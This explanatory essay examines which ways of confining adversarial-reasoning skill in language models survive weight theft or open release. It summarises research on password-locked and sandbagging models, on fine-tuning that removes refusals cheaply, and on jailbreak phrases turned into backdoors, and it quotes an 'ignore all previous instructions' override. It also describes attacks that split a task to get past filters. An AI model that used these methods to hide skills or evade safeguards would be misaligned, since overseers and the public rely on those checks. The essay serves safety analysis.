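# Which ways of confining adversarial reasoning survive weight theft or open release

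## What is being confined, and what does holding the weights change?

Adversarial reasoning is working out how a hostile person would exploit a system, a rule or a group of people. Fraud investigators do it when they ask how someone might cheat a benefits scheme, and so do people planning to cheat it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do some of this work, and their developers would like to offer it to investigators but not to fraudsters. A confinement is an arrangement with that aim. Several of the many available confinements work only while the model stays on the developer's computers, so they stop working if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download or someone steals it.

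The term "adversarial reasoning" has a military past. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, defined it as computational methods for inferring and anticipating an enemy's perceptions, intents and actions. They divided it into recognising opponents' plans, detecting their deceptions, and making a plan that allows for their countermoves. They said it could also be used in law enforcement and financial fraud detection. Teachers of computer security use the term "adversarial thinking", but Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, found no commonly accepted definition of it. One definition they quote, from the journal editor Melissa Dark, covers studying the rules of a system for ways to "exploit and subvert" them, in social and physical space as well as online. This includes fraud, election disruption, supply-chain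 sabotage and manipulation, even when they involve no hacking.

### The election office

An election office might use a model to foresee how someone could disrupt its voting. Offices already do this by hand. Before the American midterms of November 2026, staff in Florence, Arizona, imagined fires, power cuts and bomb threats and worked out fallback plans, according to Mint's *America's election officials are ready for trouble*. The federal Election Assistance Commission's *Election Scenario Test Deck* (2026) is a pack of cards for such exercises. Staff draw a scenario, read it aloud and ask which of their policies, people and supplies would cover it. At least 71% of local election officials had done some planning for disruption, according to a 2026 survey cited in Wire's *Poll workers train for FBI, National Guard scenarios ahead of midterms*.

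Given the office's procedures, polling places and staffing plan, a capable model could go further than a pack of cards and list the weak points of that particular election, with a remedy for each. A table in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) pairs threats with remedies in this way. The remedy for false information about when and where to vote is a campaign of correct information through every available partner, and the remedy for fake websites is an official .gov address. Without the remedies, the table is a list of ways to disrupt an election. The office and a saboteur need the same analysis, so a developer who wants to serve only the office has to either decide whom to help based on who is asking or keep the skill out of the copies that strangers can get.

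Researchers have seldom tested confinement on a skill like adversarial reasoning. Most of their experiments use knowledge of biology, or harmful requests in general, as a stand-in.

### Weights, training and prompts

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a much shorter program that uses them. The program converts text into numbers, combines those numbers with the weights through multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

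Pretraining sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The developer's computers go through a large collection of text, repeatedly comparing the model's prediction of the next token with the token that follows. They compute the loss, a single number measuring the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the model produces fluent text. The weights also encode much about the subjects of that text, including elections and sabotage, although nobody chose to teach the model how to disrupt an election.

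Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a finished model with a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to make a model polite or to make it refuse certain requests. It requires the weights and some hardware, and it works equally well for removing those refusals.

A system prompt is text that the service places ahead of each user's message, such as an instruction to discuss disruption only with staff of the election office. It doesn't change the weights, so the same model still runs without it.

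Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides hardware, they need only the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which RAND notes they might infer from the structure of the weights.

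### Where a restriction can sit

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, sorts the available methods by whether the developer intervenes in the training data, the learning process, or the system around the finished model. After a theft or a download, it is more useful to ask what the file of weights contains. The file may contain the skill without the restriction, the intact skill with the restriction on top, or it may lack the skill.

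Deployment-level controls operate around the model and leave its weights unchanged. A system prompt can forbid a subject. Access rules and account checks can restrict the disruption planner to election staff. Classifiers, which are separate models that screen text, can block a suspicious request before it reaches the model or a suspicious answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring can identify an account that repeatedly makes suspicious requests.

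**Some methods train restrictions into the weights but leave the skill intact.** Refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests being refused. Role conditioning trains it to show the skill only under a given role, tag or password, such as a code word in the election office's system prompt. Tamper-resistant training tries to keep a safeguard working after an attacker's fine-tuning, often by simulating such attacks during training. Jain and colleagues (2023, quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025) describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that it rarely alters, so a little further fine-tuning on a relevant task revives them.

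**The model can lack the skill.** Data filtering leaves material on a subject out of training, so the model never learns it. A developer can then train a separate specialist model for the election office. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the gold standard, but prohibitively expensive when there are many skills to separate. Branching costs less, because the developer trains one filtered model and fine-tunes a copy of it for each purpose. An adapter costs even less. It is a small set of added weights that carries the skill and attaches to the shared model when an approved user needs it. The method Roland and colleagues propose builds removable modules into the network during pretraining and steers the training on each sensitive subject mainly into its own module. Developers can then delete modules to produce versions without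 the skill.

Unlearning, which further trains a model to remove a skill it already has, is harder to classify. The result belongs with filtered models if the skill is removed, and with refusals if it is only hidden. Siddiqui and colleagues call these outcomes removal and suppression, and they cite evidence that unlearning can leave traces from which the skill re-emerges. Someone who only talks to the model may be unable to tell which has happened, since he gets no useful answer about the county's polling places either way.

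### Customer, downloader, thief

Three kinds of people might want the election model for the wrong purpose, and they start from different files.

| | Customer of a hosted service | Downloader of an open release | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None: text goes in, text comes out | The version that the developer published | Whatever versions the theft reached |
| System prompt, filters, account checks | Apply to every request | Optional, even if published | Optional, even if stolen |
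| Held-back adapters, modules, specialist models | Use by permission, no files | None | Perhaps |
| Training data and code | None | Only what the developer published | Perhaps |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | No | No |

The developer has the most room to correct mistakes when users are only customers of a hosted model. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which was being downloaded over three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but could not recall the copies. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. This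 gives customers one of the tools an attacker with the weights would have, but the developer can still inspect the training examples and close the account.

Someone who downloads an open release gets only what the developer published, which may not include the election module. What a thief gets depends on where he broke in, and it may include the module, the specialist model, or a version from before the safety training. RAND counts at least one known leak of a leading model, arguably two. Weights are also easier to steal whole than the knowledge of how to build them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief may therefore have a complete model and still be unable to train another like it, but he seldom has to, because fine-tuning the stolen one is far easier.

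The developer can add protections only before the weights are released or stolen, and has to guess what attackers will try. Anyone who then holds the weights can use techniques invented later, and can keep trying unobserved. A customer who keeps probing the election service leaves a record and may lose his account, but someone with the weights can ruin a copy, discard it and start again from the original as often as he likes.

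### Recovery cost

Given those conditions, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that making recovery harder is still useful because most realistic attackers have limited means, even if one with unlimited resources would succeed. Survival is therefore a matter of degree, measured by recovery effort, which is the data, computation and expertise an attacker needs to bring the skill back to a stated level.

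The figure means little without a comparison, and the natural one is the cost of teaching the skill to a similar model that never had it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes two versions of the election model and that neither gives a stranger any help in disrupting a county's vote. The locked version has the skill under a trained refusal. The gapped version never saw the material. An attacker fine-tunes each of them until it finds as many weak points in a set of practice elections as the office's own copy does. The locked version takes 100 examples and the gapped version 100,000, so the lock costs the attacker 0.1% of what the skill would cost to teach from nothing. At five minutes to write an example, that is one working day against a little over four years. An unlearned version that took 50,000 examples would be half as good as a true gap; one that took 500 would be hardly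 better than the lock. (A hundred is a realistic figure for a lock. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse current techniques for making open models resist misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).)

The ratio suggests whether the method hid the skill (near zero) or the attacker has to teach it again (near one). Whether he will bother depends on the absolute cost, which can fall sharply while the ratio stays the same. If somebody posts 100,000 suitable examples online, he can download them instead of spending the four years writing them. The computing may be cheap as well. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they consider it unclear how much the need for training data would hinder an attacker. Once one person has unlocked a model, he can also share it with others,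 who then don't have to repeat the work. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

One of the two main ways to measure recovery is to fix the attacker's budget and see how much of the skill returns. Roland and colleagues do this in tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, giving the attacker 512 passages of text on the removed subject, about half a million tokens. They express the result as a compute ratio, where 0.3 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model did after 30% of its training. They add that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power should expect partial recovery even from a model that never saw the material.

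Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, fix the level of skill and count the updates needed to reach it. They choose a set of attack examples, a loss $\epsilon$ at which the skill counts as recovered, and an attack $\mathcal{A}$, which specifies the weights to train, the algorithm and the size of the steps. If $\theta$ stands for the released weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ updates, the recovery time is

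$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\},$$

the first update at which the average loss $L$ on the attack examples is expected to be down to $\epsilon$. It is infinite if the attack never gets there. Against someone free to choose his attack, the fastest one counts. A developer who tries three attacks and finds that the quickest takes 10,000 updates has therefore learnt that recovery takes *at most* 10,000, which is not the assurance he was after.

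Rosati and colleagues also prove that the absence of information about a skill does not by itself guarantee slow recovery, because two models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. As an invented example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $a \times b$. The settings (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) both give 1, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But a small training step changes the product in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 64 for the second, so the same step moves the second model's output about 32 times as far. An attacker could get much the same effect in this example by taking larger steps, which is why a description of the attack should include the step size. For the same reason, comparing a locked model with one that never had the skill is fair only if the attacker has tuned his method separately for each.

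## Why do prompts, access rules and filters stop working once someone else runs the model?

Anyone who has a model's weights can get past a deployment-level control without retraining the model. The weights already contain the skill at full strength, so the recovery time, as Rosati and colleagues define it, is zero updates. An attacker pays only to get the model running, and the control adds nothing to that cost.

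### One request through a hosted service

Suppose an employee of the election office asks the hosted model which of the county's polling places would be easiest to disable, and how to protect them. A typical service handles her question in six steps.

| Step | What it does with her question | In a copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Confirms that the office's account may use the disruption planner | No |
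| System prompt | Puts the developer's instructions in front of the question | No |
| Input classifier | Scores the question for signs of misuse, then blocks it or lets it through | No |
| Model | Writes the answer | Yes |
| Output classifier | Scores the answer before she sees it | No |
| Logging | Stores the exchange for later review | No |

All of this happens on machines the developer owns or rents. The account check and the log are ordinary software, and the system prompt is a document. The classifiers have weights, but they are stored in separate files from the model's weights.

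Some of the steps depend on others. The system prompt may state that the user works for the county. The model can't verify this, so the statement is reliable only because the account check came first. The log can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single question, such as an account that asks about one polling place a day until it has covered the county.

### Who enforces the control

The argument that these controls fail after a theft or a download has three premises:

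1. The model works without the controls around it.
2. Whoever operates the computers decides which programs run on them.
3. The attacker operates the computers.

So a control applies to the attacker's requests only if he chooses to apply it. Siddiqui and colleagues reach the same conclusion about open models, whose users can modify or bypass any part of the system around them. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that with open weights, "those safeguards are gone".

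A developer who wants controls to keep working once someone else runs the model has to make the model depend on them. The developer can try to do this by training a role or a password into the weights.

### Missing software, missing hardware and licences

Running a model requires serving software, the program that does the arithmetic, as well as the weights. This is hardly an obstacle for open models, since free serving software exists. A thief with a company's private model may have to write his own, which is skilled work and might take a long time. But he has to write it only once, and he can give it to others.

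Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, has about 3 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 6 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Suppose the election model has a trillion weights (an invented figure, as are the prices here). It would take up 2,000 gigabytes, and just holding it in memory would require 25 chips of 80 gigabytes each. At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, the attacker would pay $75 an hour, or $600 for an eight-hour day. This would put off a bored teenager but probably not an organised fraud ring, and certainly not a foreign intelligence service. Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, cuts the number of chips to seven but makes the model somewhat worse.

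If an attacker rents the machines he runs the model on, their owner could turn him away. That would be a real control, but the owner would have to enforce it, and owners usually know more about who their customers are than about what those customers ask the model.

The licence for an open release can forbid election interference, and a company that offers the model to the public might keep the filters on to avoid being sued. But a thief has accepted no licence, and someone planning to sabotage an election has little reason to worry about breach of contract. The developer would also have to find out about the breach, which is hard when, as CBS News points out, people can run open models on their own hardware.

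These obstacles have some value because they can delay an attacker or persuade him to give up, but none of them screens requests. A saboteur who has the chips gets the same answers as the election office, while a small county without them is shut out.

### One model under two names

Anthropic sells two versions of one model, which supports the premise that a model works without its controls. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). EWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) adds that only certain American organisations can use Mythos for now. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own account of its tests, describes the two as configurations "sharing identical model weights".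 They differ only in the safeguards around the model.

For cybersecurity, those safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier model then checks the flagged traffic, and the service uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. When it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The classifiers triggered consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyber skill, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives its users no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

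With the safeguards off, the same weights did very well on those tests. In one, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked for a working attack. The model produced one in 245 of 250 trials. The safeguards that keep the public from using that skill must therefore be outside the weights, so a thief who copied the weights of Fable 5.1 would have Mythos 5.1 and could run it without the classifiers.

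The thief would also have the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model. Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages with the production classifiers off, so the results give a fair idea of how a stolen copy would behave before anyone fine-tuned it. The model's responses were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the system prompt of the claude.ai website, which the thief can leave out.

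The prompt made almost no difference on elections. Anthropic tested 300 election-related requests that broke its rules, and 99.67% of responses were harmless without the prompt, compared with 100% with it. In longer conversations with a persistent simulated user, the model behaved appropriately 90% of the time without the prompt and 88% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the protection here came from training, so a thief would have to do more than remove the prompt to get around it.

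Those figures don't show how the model would respond to a saboteur who poses as an election official and asks for a list of weaknesses to fix. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. On a hosted service, the account check can catch the impostor, but a stolen copy runs without that check, and the model has no evidence of who he is beyond his own claim.

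The case is also only a partial example of adversarial reasoning. The classifiers that separate Fable from Mythos cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic doesn't describe a similar division for fraud or election planning.

### Roles set by a prompt

The simplest form of role conditioning is a sentence in the system prompt. It might tell the model that it is assisting a county's election security staff and should discuss disruption with nobody else. The model receives this sentence and the user's question as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to prioritize their instructions over a user's, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that this ranking is hard to enforce and that users can easily get around system prompts. Someone running their own copy can do so even more easily, by deleting the restriction or by leaving it in place and claiming to be election staff.

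In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) used a prompt to make Llama 3.2 3B withhold what it knew about the Harry Potter books. The prompt, placed before each question, told the model to respond as if it had never known the books. The researchers then asked 500 questions about them and compared the answers with reference answers using ROUGE-L. This score, given here from 0 to 100, is based on the length of the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

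| | Ordinary question | With a contrary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Prefix telling the model to withhold | 4.52 | 37.62 |

Adding an instruction to ignore all previous instructions reversed about 93% of the drop in score that the prefix had caused, or $(37.62-4.52)/(39.99-4.52)$. The same instruction barely changed the model's score without a prefix, so it seems to have cancelled the prefix rather than supplied knowledge.

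Zhong and colleagues defeated the prefix using only prompts, without touching the weights. A customer of a hosted service could try the same thing, so the weakness exists even before the developer loses the weights. Someone who has the weights can remove the prefix and get the full 39.99 without a contrary prompt.

Llama 3.2 3B is very small by current standards, and facts from a novel are a poor stand-in for the ability to plan an attack on an election. A larger model might well follow its system prompt more reliably, but its restrictions can still fail. Mindgard, a company that tests the defences of AI systems, got past those of Kimi 2.6, a powerful open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to CBS News, Mindgard's researcher interfered with the model's system instructions and persuaded it that it was running in a secure test environment. The whole exercise, including later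 steps that loosened its restrictions further, took a week.

### What these controls do while the weights are secure

Filters on a hosted service can be hard to beat. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards of Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked harmless and hid the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Someone with the weights could have stated the aim in the first message, because no filter would have been checking it.

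A filter that sees one conversation at a time can miss a task split in this way, which is a reason to keep logs. When Anthropic released the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it began requiring that all traffic on models of this class be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The company thought it was probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them on a large scale. This plan is sensible only for a company that can monitor its customers' use of the model.

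The developer can also act on what it sees. CBS News reported that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used its findings to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic has also changed its filters between releases, and those on Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than those on Fable 5 did at launch. It can shut off a model, too, as it did when it suspended access to both June models and later restored it.

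Hosted controls have a further advantage in confining adversarial reasoning. A model that has never read a plan for disrupting an election might still put one together from ordinary facts about voting procedures, staffing and traffic. Siddiqui and colleagues call this problem compositional generalisation and consider controls around the model the best suited to it. A classifier can block the finished plan wherever its parts came from, whereas a developer who filters the training data would have to anticipate every useful combination.

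The filters can also block defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's investigators needed to analyze the attackers' software. The safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead, CBS News reports. An election office asking how to sabotage its own polling places could easily be blocked too. Anthropic verifies the identities of biologists and security specialists and then relaxes the relevant filters, which it can do for one customer without changing the model that everyone else uses.

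## Does a refusal, role or password trained into the weights keep the skill locked?

A restriction trained into the weights is copied along with them, so nobody can remove it just by leaving out a piece of software. But trained refusals, roles and passwords only control when the model uses a skill. A role or password must leave the skill in place for approved users, and ordinary refusal training doesn't remove it either. An attacker therefore only has to change when the model uses the skill, which takes very little training.

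### Building a password lock

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built locked models to find out whether fine-tuning can reveal skills that a model hides from its testers. The same recipe would suit an election office that wanted a code word. The locked model learns to imitate a strong model when the password is in the prompt and a weak model when it isn't. Its training set is

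$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,\ W(x)) : x\in P\}\ \cup\ \{(k+x+k,\ S(x)) : x\in P\}$$

Each pair consists of a prompt and the answer the locked model learns to give. $P$ is a collection of problems, $W(x)$ is the weak model's answer to problem $x$, and $S(x)$ is the strong model's. The password, $k$, goes before and after the problem. For the election office, the question of which polling places are easiest to disable would appear twice, once with the password and followed by a thorough analysis, and once without the password and followed by a vague list like one a much smaller model would write. A stranger who gets the vague list may well conclude that the model is bad at this, since it hasn't refused anything.

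The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish," into 80% of the weak examples so that the model would not respond to just any odd sentence.

### Opening it without the password

The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the weights and some good answers from another source, but not the password. They fine-tuned the locked models on those answers for many passes. Each model had about 7 billion weights, and the tasks were harmless stand-ins for a dangerous skill.

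| Task | Problems | Source of the good answers | How much came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | Nearly all; one answer was often enough for most of it |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | Nearly all; one answer was often enough for most of it |
| Explaining a program's mistake | 3,726 | Reference explanations | A large part, quickly, but well short of the full skill |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Correct answers | Most of it, after a few hundred answers |

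Using 512 answers was not much better than using four, except on multiple choice. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The shortfall on program mistakes probably came from the reference explanations, because it disappeared when the researchers replaced them with the strong model's own answers.

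Unlocking one area also helped to unlock others. Fine-tuning on 512 good answers from one area of mathematics restored the other areas just as well, and in a model locked on both programming and mathematics, answers from one subject helped to unlock the other. This happened even when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Unlocking spread unevenly between multiple-choice subjects. So a developer who puts fraud behind one password and election disruption behind another shouldn't assume that the second stays locked once someone unlocks the first.

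A role can serve as the password. In one variation, the model learned to answer well when a mathematics problem was in English and badly when it was in Spanish with a different notation. Training on a few good Spanish answers unlocked it as easily as the ordinary password-locked models. An election model trained to help only when the prompt describes a county security office would probably be no harder to unlock, since the description works as a longer password.

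Training the lock in from the start helped a little. In an artificial task with very small models (18 million weights), models trained from scratch with the lock took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but a small number of examples was still enough.

Some of the skill may come back without any training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies models that perform below their ability, including password-locked models trained to answer incorrectly without the password. Supplying the opening of the model's reply partially recovered the suppressed skill. A second version of the lock also trained the model's activations to differ when the password was missing, on the assumption that this would make the lock harder to break. Defences designed to resist fine-tuning go further.

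### How fast ordinary refusals go

Password locks are used mostly in research, but almost every public chatbot has trained refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on between 10 and 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish attacked Meta's largest Llama 2 model by training an adapter for it (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, added a jailbreak phrase to every training example and used the same phrase when testing the resulting model (*Illusory Safety*, 2025).

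| Attack | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% of answers rated most harmful | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 10 | 0.3% of answers rated most harmful | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 100 | 0.3% of answers rated most harmful | 80.0% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | A private synthetic set | 95% of requests refused | 0.6% |
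| Murphy and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 distilled to 70B | 3,000, half of them harmless | Harmfulness score of 6% at most | Over 80% |

These tests cover harmful requests in general. They use different measures, so the rows are better for judging the size of each change than for ranking the models. Murphy and colleagues got similar results from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through their makers' fine-tuning services, even though those services check training data.

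The ten-example attack on Llama 2 7B took five updates to the weights. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200, including the cost of generating their examples. The following year, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that the computing needed to strip the safety training from Llama 3 cost under $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and under $2.50 for the 70-billion one. The smaller model took five minutes on one chip and the larger one 45 minutes, so the time grew roughly in line with size. If that held for a trillion weights, the computing would cost about $36. The true figure could easily be ten times that, because a model that large needs many chips working together, but even that would be less than a day's rent for the machines needed to run it.

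According to *Badllama 3*, an attacker can then distribute the result as an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the same model can attach.

**Training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals.** Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model adopts an obedient new identity and carries out innocent requests. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers in the most harmful grade to 87.3% of the test requests, and Llama 2 did so for up to 72.1%. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used public collection of ordinary instruction data, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A county that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own election manuals could therefore weaken its refusals unintentionally. Fraud and political campaigning, two of the test categories closest to adversarial reasoning outside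 computer security, were among the categories where harmless training consistently weakened refusals most.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it less capable. After Lermen and colleagues did so, their model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. Cruder attacks can damage the model, though. One of Murphy and colleagues' versions of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that their quality had fallen sharply. A refusal rate near zero therefore doesn't show that an attacker has recovered the whole skill.

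The follow-up paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), found that training GPT-4 on a jailbreak phrase had little effect on its answers when the phrase was absent. The phrase worked as a backdoor, so the attackers had in effect installed their own password. Qi and colleagues did this deliberately, using 100 harmful examples that contained three trigger words and 100 refusals that didn't. Their model's answers received the worst grade 4.2% of the time without the words and 63.3% with them. It is evidently easy to make a skill depend on a password, but hard to prevent the next person from changing that condition.

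A company that sells fine-tuning can make it harder to train away a model's refusals by adding its own safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Someone training their own copy of a model would leave the refusals out.

All the models in these tests are at least a year old, but there is little reason to expect ordinary refusals in newer ones to last much longer. Murphy and colleagues report that larger and more capable models can be even more vulnerable to some of these attacks.

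### Releasing gpt-oss without relying on its refusals

When OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assumed that further training could remove the model's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked the model before release, as reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it much further, with machine-learning expertise, good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing.

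The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained toward those that earn a reward. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks with mild adjustment of the settings. They then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

The attack produced large gains in biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored roughly zero because it always refused, while the attacked version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Part of the gain came from removing refusals and part from additional skill, especially in using a web browser. The attacked model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

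The gains in cybersecurity were slight and within the margin of error. The original model had never refused those tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which a few hundred more security exercises did little to fix.

OpenAI compared the attacked gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High", the level at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It also scored lower in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training the model didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

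OpenAI's decision to publish thus relied on how little the unlocked model could do. This reasoning is sound if the attack was strong enough, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The reasoning also works only for models whose full skill is tolerable. A developer could hardly apply it to Claude Mythos 5.1, given that model's skill at turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI didn't test election disruption or fraud, so the study doesn't estimate how much an unlocked gpt-oss could help a saboteur.

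### Hidden or absent

Fine-tuning can elicit a skill that is already in the weights or teach one that isn't, and the two halves of the gpt-oss study differ in this way. The two cases may look identical until training starts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to define the difference mathematically in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

The measure they propose, excess description length, adds up how much worse the model does on each new example than it will do once training is over:

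$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The total, in bits, is the amount of useful information the model absorbed from the data.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the locked and gapped election models both start with a loss of 6 bits per example and finish at 1. The locked model's loss is 6 on the first example, 2 on the second and 1 from then on, so it has absorbed 5 + 1 = 6 bits. The gapped model's loss falls evenly from 6 to 1 over 5,000 examples, averaging 2.5 bits above the final level, so it has absorbed about 12,500 bits. A developer could run this comparison before release to see which kind of model it has. The early drop can be misleading,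 however. Donoway and colleagues show that a model learning the expected answer format also produces a brief early effect.

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models and found that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited the attacker to training a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap, and ten thousand weights is only one in 700,000 of a 7-billion-weight model.

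Both studies deal mainly with ordinary abilities, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, that pretraining leaves in a model without making them easy to use. Developers didn't lock these abilities on purpose, so the findings make the password results less likely to be a quirk of artificial locks.

### Skills that attackers can't demonstrate

The best argument for trained locks is that poor training examples unlock less of the skill, and a saboteur who needs the model to write expert plans for disrupting an election can't write good examples himself. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they would have with the password. Adding more weak answers didn't close the gap. A lock might therefore hold longer on a skill that is well beyond the people trying to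 open it.

The argument gives little support to refusals. To remove a refusal, an attacker only has to show the model examples of compliance, because the model already has the expertise. Qi and colleagues needed only ten innocent conversations, and OpenAI's first step was to reward compliance. The argument applies better to a password lock, because a locked model has learnt to give bad answers and needs some indication of what a good one looks like.

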